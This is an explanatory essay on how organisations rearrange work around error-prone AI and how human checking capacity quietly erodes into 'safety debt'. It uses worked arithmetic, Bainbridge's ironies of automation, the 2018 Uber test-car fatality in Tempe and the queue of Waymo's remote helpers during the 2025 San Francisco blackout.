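# Redesigning work around unreliable AI, and the safety debt it can hide

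## How organisations build work around AI that makes mistakes

Most organisations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) know that it will make mistakes. They adopt it because it is fast and cheap, and they rearrange the work so that people catch the mistakes or the mistakes do little harm. Such a workflow redesign changes who does what, in which order and with which checks, so that AI can do part of the work. Hospitals, accounting firms, software companies and operators of driverless cars have all made such changes, and airlines made similar ones decades earlier for the autopilot.

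Suppose a benefits office adopts an AI system that drafts decisions and letters. Caseworkers used to read each application, look up the applicant's income, work out the payment and write the letter. Now they read the AI's draft and approve or correct it. The office gets through more applications with the same staff, but the caseworkers' job is now to judge decisions rather than draft them. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) lists this shift from production to evaluation among four reasons why people can lose productivity with generative AI tools.

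### The main designs

The simplest design is to have a person check every output. This works only if that person reads the four-hundredth draft of the week as closely as the first, and knows the rules well enough to notice when a well-written draft is wrong. Heavy reliance on people is common, at least with AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of these, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention.

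The weakness of this design is that approving a change takes much less effort than verifying it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a programmer reviewing AI-written code, who has to read every altered branch, work out what the code should do and run the tests to verify a change, but can approve it with one click. Even a conscientious programmer then has good reason to skim, as long as any damage from a missed bug seems distant.

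Checking a sample of the AI's output takes less work than checking all of it. A supervisor might read one draft in twenty. The other nineteen go out unread, so sampling catches few errors directly, and it is mainly useful for estimating how often the AI is wrong. That works only if the errors are frequent enough to turn up in the sample and someone acts when they do. A random sample of 500 drafts has about a 60% chance of containing no example of an error that affects one draft in a thousand.

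Many offices would rather send only the doubtful cases to a person, which works only if the software can tell which cases are doubtful. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. It compares having staff review only the cases that AI flags with having them also carry out ordinary reviews among the unflagged cases. When the simulated AI detected a smaller share of errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target with flagged-only review and 25 with the combination. Even when the AI found every error of the kinds it could detect, the counts were 21 and 27, because it could not detect some kinds at all. The combination could also leave errors in flagged cases, which got no second review if the first reviewer failed to fix them. When reviewers were less successful, 24 jurisdictions met the target with the combination. These counts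 depend on the rates fed into the simulation, but whatever the rates, flagged-only review leaves unflagged cases unchecked.

The amount of human work an AI needs is also hard to guess from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

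Where work already requires two checkers, such as two signatures on a large payment, an organisation can use AI as one of them. A second checker is useful because it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, and do so independently, only 4% of errors will get past both. If the human checker starts to follow the AI, that share rises towards 20%, even though the form still shows two checks.

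Finally, the AI can do the whole job while staff remain as part of the fallback (the people, tools and procedures that take over when the AI fails or the organisation withdraws it). This works only if the staff can still do the job and enough of them are available when needed. Correlated failure makes the second condition hard to meet, because one cause, such as a faulty update, can produce many errors or requests for help at once. A team large enough for the usual number of problems may be far too small for such a surge.

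### Errors that slip through

One line of arithmetic covers most of these designs:

**errors that slip through = cases × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that staff find and correct. If staff see only the cases that the software flags as doubtful, the catch rate is the share of errors flagged multiplied by the share of flagged errors that staff correct.

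The figures below are invented. They follow the benefits office through three periods, each with 10,000 cases.

| Period | AI error rate | AI errors | Catch rate | Caught | Slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5% | 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| After the AI improves | 1% | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| The AI gets worse again | 5% | 500 | 40% | 200 | 300 |

In the middle period, 60 wrong decisions reach the public, down from 100 at launch. The staff catch a much smaller share of the AI's errors, but the AI makes so few that this hardly matters. Then perhaps the supplier ships a bad update, or the government amends the benefit rules and the AI goes on applying the old ones. The error rate returns to its original 5%, and the office lets through three times as many errors as it did at launch.

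The safety debt here is the gap between the 60 errors that get through in an ordinary period and the 300 that get through in a bad one. More generally, safety debt is a loss of the ability to catch or survive AI errors that builds up while ordinary performance figures look good. If staff had still caught 80% of errors, only 100 would have got through in the bad period, the same as at launch, so the weaker check accounts for 200 of the 300. Even a partial relapse can leave the office worse off than at launch, because with a catch rate of 40% this happens once the AI's error rate passes about 1.7%.

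The office cannot see this from its own records, which show 40 corrections in the middle period. There would also be 40 corrections if the AI had an error rate of 0.5% and staff still caught 80% of errors, but then only 10 errors would slip through instead of 60. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to measure the catch rate separately, for example by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work.

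There are two reasons to expect the catch rate to fall as the AI improves. First, better accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer, and human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out in its discussion of AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences. Second, checking becomes less worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models when a draft is worth checking. In its test, looking up one line of a company's accounts took 3 minutes, checking every line took 27 minutes, and an escaped error meant 10 hours (600 minutes) lost. Checking every line was therefore worthwhile only when more than 27/600 of drafts, or 4.5%, contained an error. With those figures, a reviewer in the invented office would have good reason to check everything at launch and to stop once the AI had improved.

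In the same test, the reviewer checked more when the stated error rate rose, though not in the pattern the model predicts. The reviewer was an AI model, so the result is not direct evidence about people. But if caseworkers behave similarly, a warning that the AI has got worse might restore much of the lost catch rate, and the figure of 300 would be too pessimistic. Somebody would have to notice the decline and issue the warning, and the caseworkers would still have to be able to recognise an error when they look for one.

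The formula treats every error as equally harmful. It also leaves out the errors caseworkers made when they did the whole job themselves, which a fair comparison with the old office would include. A rise in the number of cases can also outweigh a gain in accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while AI-assisted development triples the applications it receives, so harmful approvals rise by half.

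### Where the word "debt" comes from

"Safety debt" borrows from the programmer Ward Cunningham's idea of "technical debt", and is not a settled technical term. In a 1992 report, quoted in Cutter's *Ward Cunningham*, Cunningham compared shipping first-time code to borrowing: "A little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly". Every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill. Engineers have since applied the idea to machine-learning systems.

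Other papers use "safety debt" differently. The position paper *Position* defines "AI safety debt" as the cost of closing the gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. This debt belongs to developers and concerns the AI system itself. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) catalogues engineering problems such as "build debt" and "compatibility debt". The closest concept to the meaning used here is "capability debt", from Rohde's *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026). It arises when an organisation keeps up its visible output by weakening the skill, review capacity and apprenticeship that reliable work needs. In Rohde's account, it begins with "masking", when managers take plausible output as proof that the AI has replaced a human ability. "Erosion" follows when they act on that belief, for instance by hiring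 less, and the organisation loses some of that ability. The paper is a conceptual synthesis and has no new data on how often this happens.

The debt metaphor can mislead. Fowler warns in *Technical Debt* that even in software, the debt does not really behave like a loan, since teams that skimp on quality to go faster can end up slower within weeks. Safety debt is even less like a loan, because a borrower agrees to a known sum, while the benefits office never decided to let its catch rate fall and is not told how much safety debt it has built up.

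### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known account of how a human check weakens over time is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which covers process plants, where operators control continuous industrial processes, and adds examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The two main ones are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

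Taking over a process requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Someone who has only watched the controls for a long time may have become inexperienced again. A takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

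Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute. Bainbridge pointed out that the people monitoring the automated plants of the day were former manual operators, and that the plants depended on their skills. Later operators, who had never run a plant by hand, would not have those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at a given moment. Manual operators might arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly lacks that feel and must decide on minimal information.

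Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

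The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than the operator and weighs more factors. The operator therefore cannot retrace its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is an unreliable basis for approving the computer's choices. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was not possible, giving them practice on a simulator.

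The point about smooth, well-timed control does not carry over to an office, because no process runs out of control while a caseworker thinks, and a puzzling application can usually wait until the morning. The impossible task of checking the AI also becomes more manageable, since a caseworker can often compare a draft with a payslip instead of redoing the AI's reasoning. The points about fading knowledge, poor vigilance and newcomers who never learn the work carry over almost unchanged, but they are still arguments, and organisations need to measure the size of each effect in their own workplaces.

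Later writers have mostly found that the argument still holds. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields that depend on technology and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the argument to AI agents that repeatedly pause to ask for permission. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". This worries them partly because so many safety plans, including the European Union's AI Act, rely on a human overseer. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence is developers' own accounts of losing concentration.

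### What can run down

Researchers distinguish between automation bias and automation complacency, two ways a human check can weaken. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, as when a caseworker sees a payslip that contradicts the AI's draft but approves the draft anyway. Automation complacency is reduced watchfulness over a machine that usually works, as when the caseworker no longer opens the payslip. The difference affects the remedy, because putting more evidence on the screen does little for someone who has stopped looking. More evidence can also make people more likely to accept what the AI proposes. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes how detailed explanations can have this effect by overloading them.

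Deskilling, or skill erosion, is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure of newcomers to acquire an ability because the AI does the work they would have learned from. Mis-skilling is picking up faulty habits from an AI's uncorrected mistakes. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the three terms together. The article adds the qualification that expertise is uneven within one person's practice, so a doctor with decades of experience may still have a weak grasp of a particular rare condition. Experienced doctors can therefore lack expertise in the unusual cases where the AI is most likely to need correcting.

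It helps an organisation to distinguish four things that can decline, because they probably recover at very different speeds: attention, skill, spare human capacity and the ability to leave the system. Attention may return within a day, once staff hear that the AI has been making mistakes. Lost skill takes practice to rebuild, and newcomers who never had it need someone skilled to teach them.

Spare capacity depends on hours and people. An office that has halved its staff cannot check every draft for a month, however alert and able the remaining caseworkers are. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that in software, too, the supply of human review does not grow just because AI produces more to review. An organisation with excellent staff can still lose the ability to leave an AI system if its records, procedures and contracts all run through one supplier's system. This is lock-in,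 which means that an organisation cannot readily leave an AI system because of the time, money or lost skill involved. Rohde lists deeper dependence on outside platforms as a usual result of replacing staff with AI.

### How well founded the worry is

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) maps the risks of AI agents at work using 8,356 scenarios written by a language model, gpt-4o-mini. The scenarios cover 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. They describe possible harms and are not evidence that those harms occur. "Capability erosion" was the second-largest category, with 21.3% of the scenarios. Of these, 97% concerned AI that assists a worker rather than replacing one, and most described people who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. The paper concludes that keeping a worker involved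 is not inherently safe.

Those percentages describe scenarios that the language model gpt-4o-mini wrote when researchers asked it to imagine risks. The corpus also includes 233 observed cases, 222 from public incident databases and 11 from a study of failing agents. La Malfa and colleagues used these to build their list of categories, and the 21.3% is a share of the generated scenarios only. They say the figures do not estimate how often such harms occur in real workplaces. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a selection of the scenarios at 4.03 out of 5 on average, so the worry makes sense to people who know the jobs. A second AI model rated the scenarios only 1.80 out of 5 for originality, which fits the suspicion that gpt-4o-mini was repeating a concern already common in print.

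Incident databases would not settle the question either because, as La Malfa and colleagues point out, they record harms that somebody noticed and reported, and skill fades slowly without producing an incident. In medicine, where the subject gets a lot of attention, the Association of American Medical Colleges says there is so far little empirical evidence that AI will lead to widespread professional deskilling, though it notes one worrying study from Poland.

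It therefore makes sense to look at particular cases and ask whether the redesign weakened the skills people need for later checking, and whether it left the organisation unable to work without the AI.

Some people would answer yes to both and see no problem. People have lost skills throughout history, as *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* acknowledges with the example of the printing press, and few want the old ones back. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) recalls the fear in the 1960s that calculators would ruin pupils' mathematics. They didn't, because schools protected the core skills and put more emphasis on higher-order reasoning. The article also reports doubts about the comparison, since AI is moving into judgement and interpretation, which schools turned to once calculators did the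 sums. Mitchell and colleagues raise another difference, in reply to the claim that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Users evaluate the results a search engine returns, but they have to authorise the actions an agent takes.

The objection is right about many skills. Nobody is worse off if caseworkers forget how to phrase a polite letter. But they still need to know how to work out a payment for as long as the office relies on them to notice when the AI gets one wrong. A skill becomes obsolete when people no longer need it either to check the AI's work or to take over when the AI fails. An AI reliable enough to go unchecked would remove the first need, and a second, independent system that could take over the work might remove the other. An office with neither still depends on its caseworkers' ability to do the work without the AI.

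## Uber's test cars: delayed braking and a single human monitor, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car, a modified Volvo XC90, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), attributes the death mainly to the distracted operator, but also to Uber's removal of several other protections against its software's mistakes.

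Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division that built the software, had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe. The cars drove themselves around mapped routes while operators watched the road, hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. These operators sat in the car and could take control instantly, unlike the remote helpers who assist today's driverless taxis. Uber knew its unfinished software would make mistakes and relied on the operators to catch them, though an operator might have only a few seconds to do so.

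### What Uber changed

Self-driving software sometimes detects a hazard that is not there. Streetsblog (2018) cited the journalist Timothy Lee's explanation that the more cautiously engineers program a car, the more often it slams on its brakes unnecessarily. This makes the ride uncomfortable, and Uber was in a hurry to offer paid rides in Arizona by the end of the year.

Uber dealt with false alarms by adding a one-second delay called "action suppression". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the delay applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. For one second the software withheld the braking while it rechecked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. If the danger remained, the car then braked, up to those limits, if that could still prevent a collision.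 If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, but did not brake hard to soften the impact. The delay gave false alarms time to clear before the car braked hard, but in a real emergency only the operator could brake during that second. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent a crash, only the operator could brake hard at all.

The Volvo came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two companies' systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Switching off Volvo's system solved that problem but also removed an independent check on Uber's software.

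Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and its pedestrian braking worked only up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed in the crash. But a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, supports the result. Thatcham recreated the crash with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

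Volvo's warning was off, so any alert had to come from Uber's software, which gave none when action suppression began. An alert at that point would presumably have passed every false alarm on to operators. Without an alert, they had to spot the emergency themselves.

Uber also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road from the driver's seat while another sat alongside with a laptop, noting unusual events and odd behaviour by the car. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* calls them the pilot and co-pilot. Uber then fitted a tablet that could log an event in one or two taps, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told investigators that this let it run more test cars. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's remaining operator had to look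 away from the road to log events, and had nobody alongside to spot a missed hazard or notice if the operator was using a phone.

### The last six seconds

The software did not recognise the danger sooner for two reasons. It made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each time it relabelled Herzberg, it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

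The table combines the NTSB's sensor data with its analysis of the camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detects her |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, stationary | No response |
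| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane | The car leaves a curve and enters a straight |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
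| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works; action suppression begins |
| 1 | – | Unchanged | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | Unchanged | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | Unchanged | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | 39 | – | Impact |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had been slowing for an upcoming right turn, and it is unclear whether the slowdown planned 0.2 seconds before impact ever began.

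Removing the one-second delay, which has received much of the attention, would not have prevented the collision on its own. By a rough calculation, braking at once within Uber's limits would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 33–35 mph, because the limits made the braking build up gradually. That might have improved Herzberg's chances of survival. The software lost more time earlier, taking 4.4 seconds after it first detected her to register an emergency.

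### Why the operator did not catch the error

Uber's design relied on the operator to take over during action suppression, but in this crash that was too late to stop the car. The NTSB calculated that stopping from 44 mph took 2.1 seconds of full braking, so an operator would have had to brake about two seconds before impact. The software didn't register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. To stop in time, the operator would have had to see the danger before the software registered it, and brake while the car seemed to be driving normally.

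An attentive person could probably have done this. Investigators estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. The lighting was good enough. In a test at the site four nights later, a police officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

Vasquez was looking down. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the drive, and she looked at the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

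The NTSB called this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software in control. Uber allowed operators to drive for up to four and a half hours before a required break, far longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit for effective watching.

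"Complacency" may be the wrong word for watching television. Vasquez put the phone in the console about 15 minutes before setting off, which looks more like a plan than a lapse of attention. People also use phones in ordinary cars, so a single crash cannot show how much the automation contributed. But between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking the phone rule, retraining nine and dismissing nine. It usually checked camera footage only after someone had reported a possible violation, so there were probably more.

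The crash is weak evidence about skill erosion, because the investigators ruled out lack of driving experience or of knowledge of the system as factors, and Vasquez had been in the job for only nine months. Uber had lost attention and spare human capacity, but its ordinary records showed little sign of this. The fleet was covering more ground with fewer people per car, and Vasquez had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber could have used footage of its operators to estimate how often they watched the road, but it hardly did so, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. Uber had built up safety debt without lock-in. It had stopped carrying passengers in the test cars in November 2017, so it could ground the whole fleet the day after the crash without stranding anyone.

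### What the Board found and what Uber changed back

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency, all of which it blamed on an inadequate safety culture. The division had no formal safety plan or operational safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager but had no safety experience. The NTSB found that Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed to the crash.

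In a separate statement, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also accused Uber's managers of complacency. He said testing had gone so well that they decided a dedicated observer was unnecessary. The managers' complacency is arguably the more important failure, because one manager's decision to trust the software removes a check from every car at once.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 and reversed nearly all the earlier changes. It put a second person back in each car. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on a rule for conflicting brake commands, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to lessen the force of a crash, and reprogrammed the software to expect jaywalkers and to remember where an object had been. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds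 and sent a report to a supervisor. Drivers could spend no more than four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two.

The incompatibility with Volvo's system had therefore been a solvable engineering problem. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, compared with up to 45 mph in Tempe. Uber also ran the crash data through its newer software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

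In 2020 Uber announced the sale of its self-driving division to Aurora, another self-driving company, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). The NTSB had recommended that Uber finish building a formal safety management system. It closed that recommendation in April 2024, according to its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

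### Who took the blame

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal post, reports that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation.

Billeaud (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, reported the arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. The defence argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by leaving Vasquez without a second employee. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone, while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. But she had told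 the NTSB that she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, and the tablet's data showed no such activity.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system at that person's expense. This happens when people blame the operator for an outcome the operator had only limited control over.

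Elish opens with the Tempe crash, writing when criminal charges were still only a possibility, but develops the idea through older accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored persistent trouble with a filter. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but argues that concentrating on them hides the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

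On the evidence, blaming Vasquez was not a mistake. She had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. She could see the road and could have taken control of the car at once by touching the brake or the wheel. Uber had trained her to watch for jaywalkers and forbidden her to use a phone while driving, and she had signed an agreement to follow its rules. Arizona law also bans drivers from watching video. The law journal post questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds.

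Elish's idea better fits how punishment was divided. Vasquez had no say in the silent one-second braking delay, the disabling of Volvo's automatic emergency braking or the lack of a second operator, yet only she was convicted of a crime. Most of the NTSB's findings about the crash concern Uber, so the agency did not place all the blame on her. She had a clear duty to watch the road, but research had clearly shown that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had left that task to one person whom it seldom checked.

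## Waymo's remote helpers in the San Francisco blackout, 2025

Waymo's taxis have no driver. When the software cannot interpret a scene with confidence, it can send a question to a person in an office, perhaps in another country. Uber had a person in every test car in Tempe, but Waymo's cars shared a pool of remote helpers. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. So many cars sent questions at once that evening that there were too few helpers to keep up, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

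### How a car asks for help

The industry calls this service remote assistance. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter (2026) that no helper watches a particular car. The software sends a request, and an available helper with the right training answers it and then returns to the pool. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. Answers take seconds on average. Helpers cannot steer or brake, and the software can reject their advice.

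Waymo told Markey that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests to helpers before anyone responds. In those cases, a slow response does no harm because the car keeps driving. However, Waymo (2026) said in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a helper's confirmation that it is safe to go. The car then waits until someone responds.

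Waiting makes sense at a single intersection, because a ten-second delay only holds up traffic, while crossing at the wrong moment could kill someone. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, describes the confirmation checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had worked in smaller outages. But waiting makes sense only if a remote helper answers quickly, and Waymo was still using the checks when its fleet had grown to about 3,000 cars.

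Other companies plan differently for an unanswered request. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith thinks this difference should affect how a vehicle is classified. Waymo describes its cars as "level 4" on the industry's standard scale, which means they can bring themselves to a safe stop without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, where the system needs a person to take over.

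### What happened on 20 December

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Waymo's filing gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | Some traffic signals are already dark, but the cars have no notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own facilities have lost power |
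| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park cars or recall them |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Waymo did not explain why the surge came at about 5 pm, after the cars had coped for five hours.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", an average of nearly two per car. The Commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove itself away. People retrieved the remaining cars, some of which had parked out of the way of traffic.

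Waymo cautioned that many things besides dark signals can cause such a stop, including congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and a wait behind a stationary vehicle. It also said that nobody can be certain a car needed help unless an expert reviews the stop. These points are fair, but the count can also understate the problem. It leaves out every wait of less than two minutes, and a car that blocked an intersection for 20 minutes before driving off would count towards the 96%.

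According to the blog post, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops happened at dark signals, the cars made more than four crossings for every long stop, so they seem to have handled most dark signals without much delay. But the 7,000 covers all of Saturday, including the hours before the surge, and presumably includes crossings that followed a long wait. Neither number shows how the cars did between 5 and 6 pm.

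### How the queue grows

An example with invented numbers shows how a moderate rise in requests can cause long delays. Suppose 600 cars share ten helpers, and each helper takes 30 seconds on average to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request for every 50 minutes of driving, or 12 a minute across the fleet. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of less than a second for a free helper. At 19 requests a minute, the helpers can still keep up, but the average wait is about 50 seconds.

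Now the lights go out, and each car sends a request for every 20 minutes of driving. That makes 30 a minute, ten more than the helpers can answer. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the number of waiting cars grows each minute by roughly:

**(600 − cars waiting) ÷ 20 − 20**

| Minutes after the surge begins | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 2.2 minutes |
| 10 | 79 | 3.9 minutes |
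| 30 | 155 | 7.8 minutes |
| 55 | 187 | 9.4 minutes |

Within five minutes, the wait for an answer to a new request is long enough that it could count as a stoppage event. The queue levels off at 200 cars, because the 400 still moving then send 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the helpers can answer. A third of the fleet is now stopped in the road, even though every helper is working at normal speed and making no mistakes.

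A real queue could be worse, because a waiting car can block other cars, which may then need help too. In pictures of the blackout, Smith saw robotaxis blocking one another, and suggested that helpers may have to free particular cars first to clear a jam. Smith also speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what the shortage of helpers alone would cause.

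Waymo told Markey that it tracks requests by city and time of day, along with projected trips and mileage, to make sure it has enough staff. This works well when cars run into problems independently. In the example, the fleet would send about 120 requests in an ordinary ten-minute period and almost never more than 200, which is what ten helpers can handle. In a blackout the failures are correlated, so records of ordinary days give little idea how many requests to expect. Sixteen helpers could keep up with the example's blackout, but if each car sent a request every five minutes instead, the company would need more than 60, most of whom would be idle on an ordinary day.

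It may be cheaper to take cars off the road before requests for help queue up. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors its helpers' workload in real time and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, bring in more helpers or move work to another centre.

Better software could make the next blackout worse if it leads Waymo to use fewer helpers. Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less often per mile than they used to, and that staffing will change accordingly. Suppose the software in the example improves until each car sends a request once every 100 minutes on ordinary days. The company could then cut its helpers from ten to five and keep them as busy as before. If a blackout still made each car send a request every 20 minutes, the queue would now level off at 400 cars, each waiting 40 minutes. The lost spare capacity is a form of safety debt,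 which would be smaller if the improvements also helped the cars cope with blackouts.

The only public figure for Waymo's staffing comes from its *Advice, not control* (2026), which reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The figure dates from February 2026, two months after the blackout. It covers every city Waymo served and includes the team that handles collisions and emergencies, so it doesn't show how many people could answer questions about San Francisco's traffic lights that evening. The helpers work from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If one centre fails, the others can take over its work, but this backup doesn't help when all four are busy.

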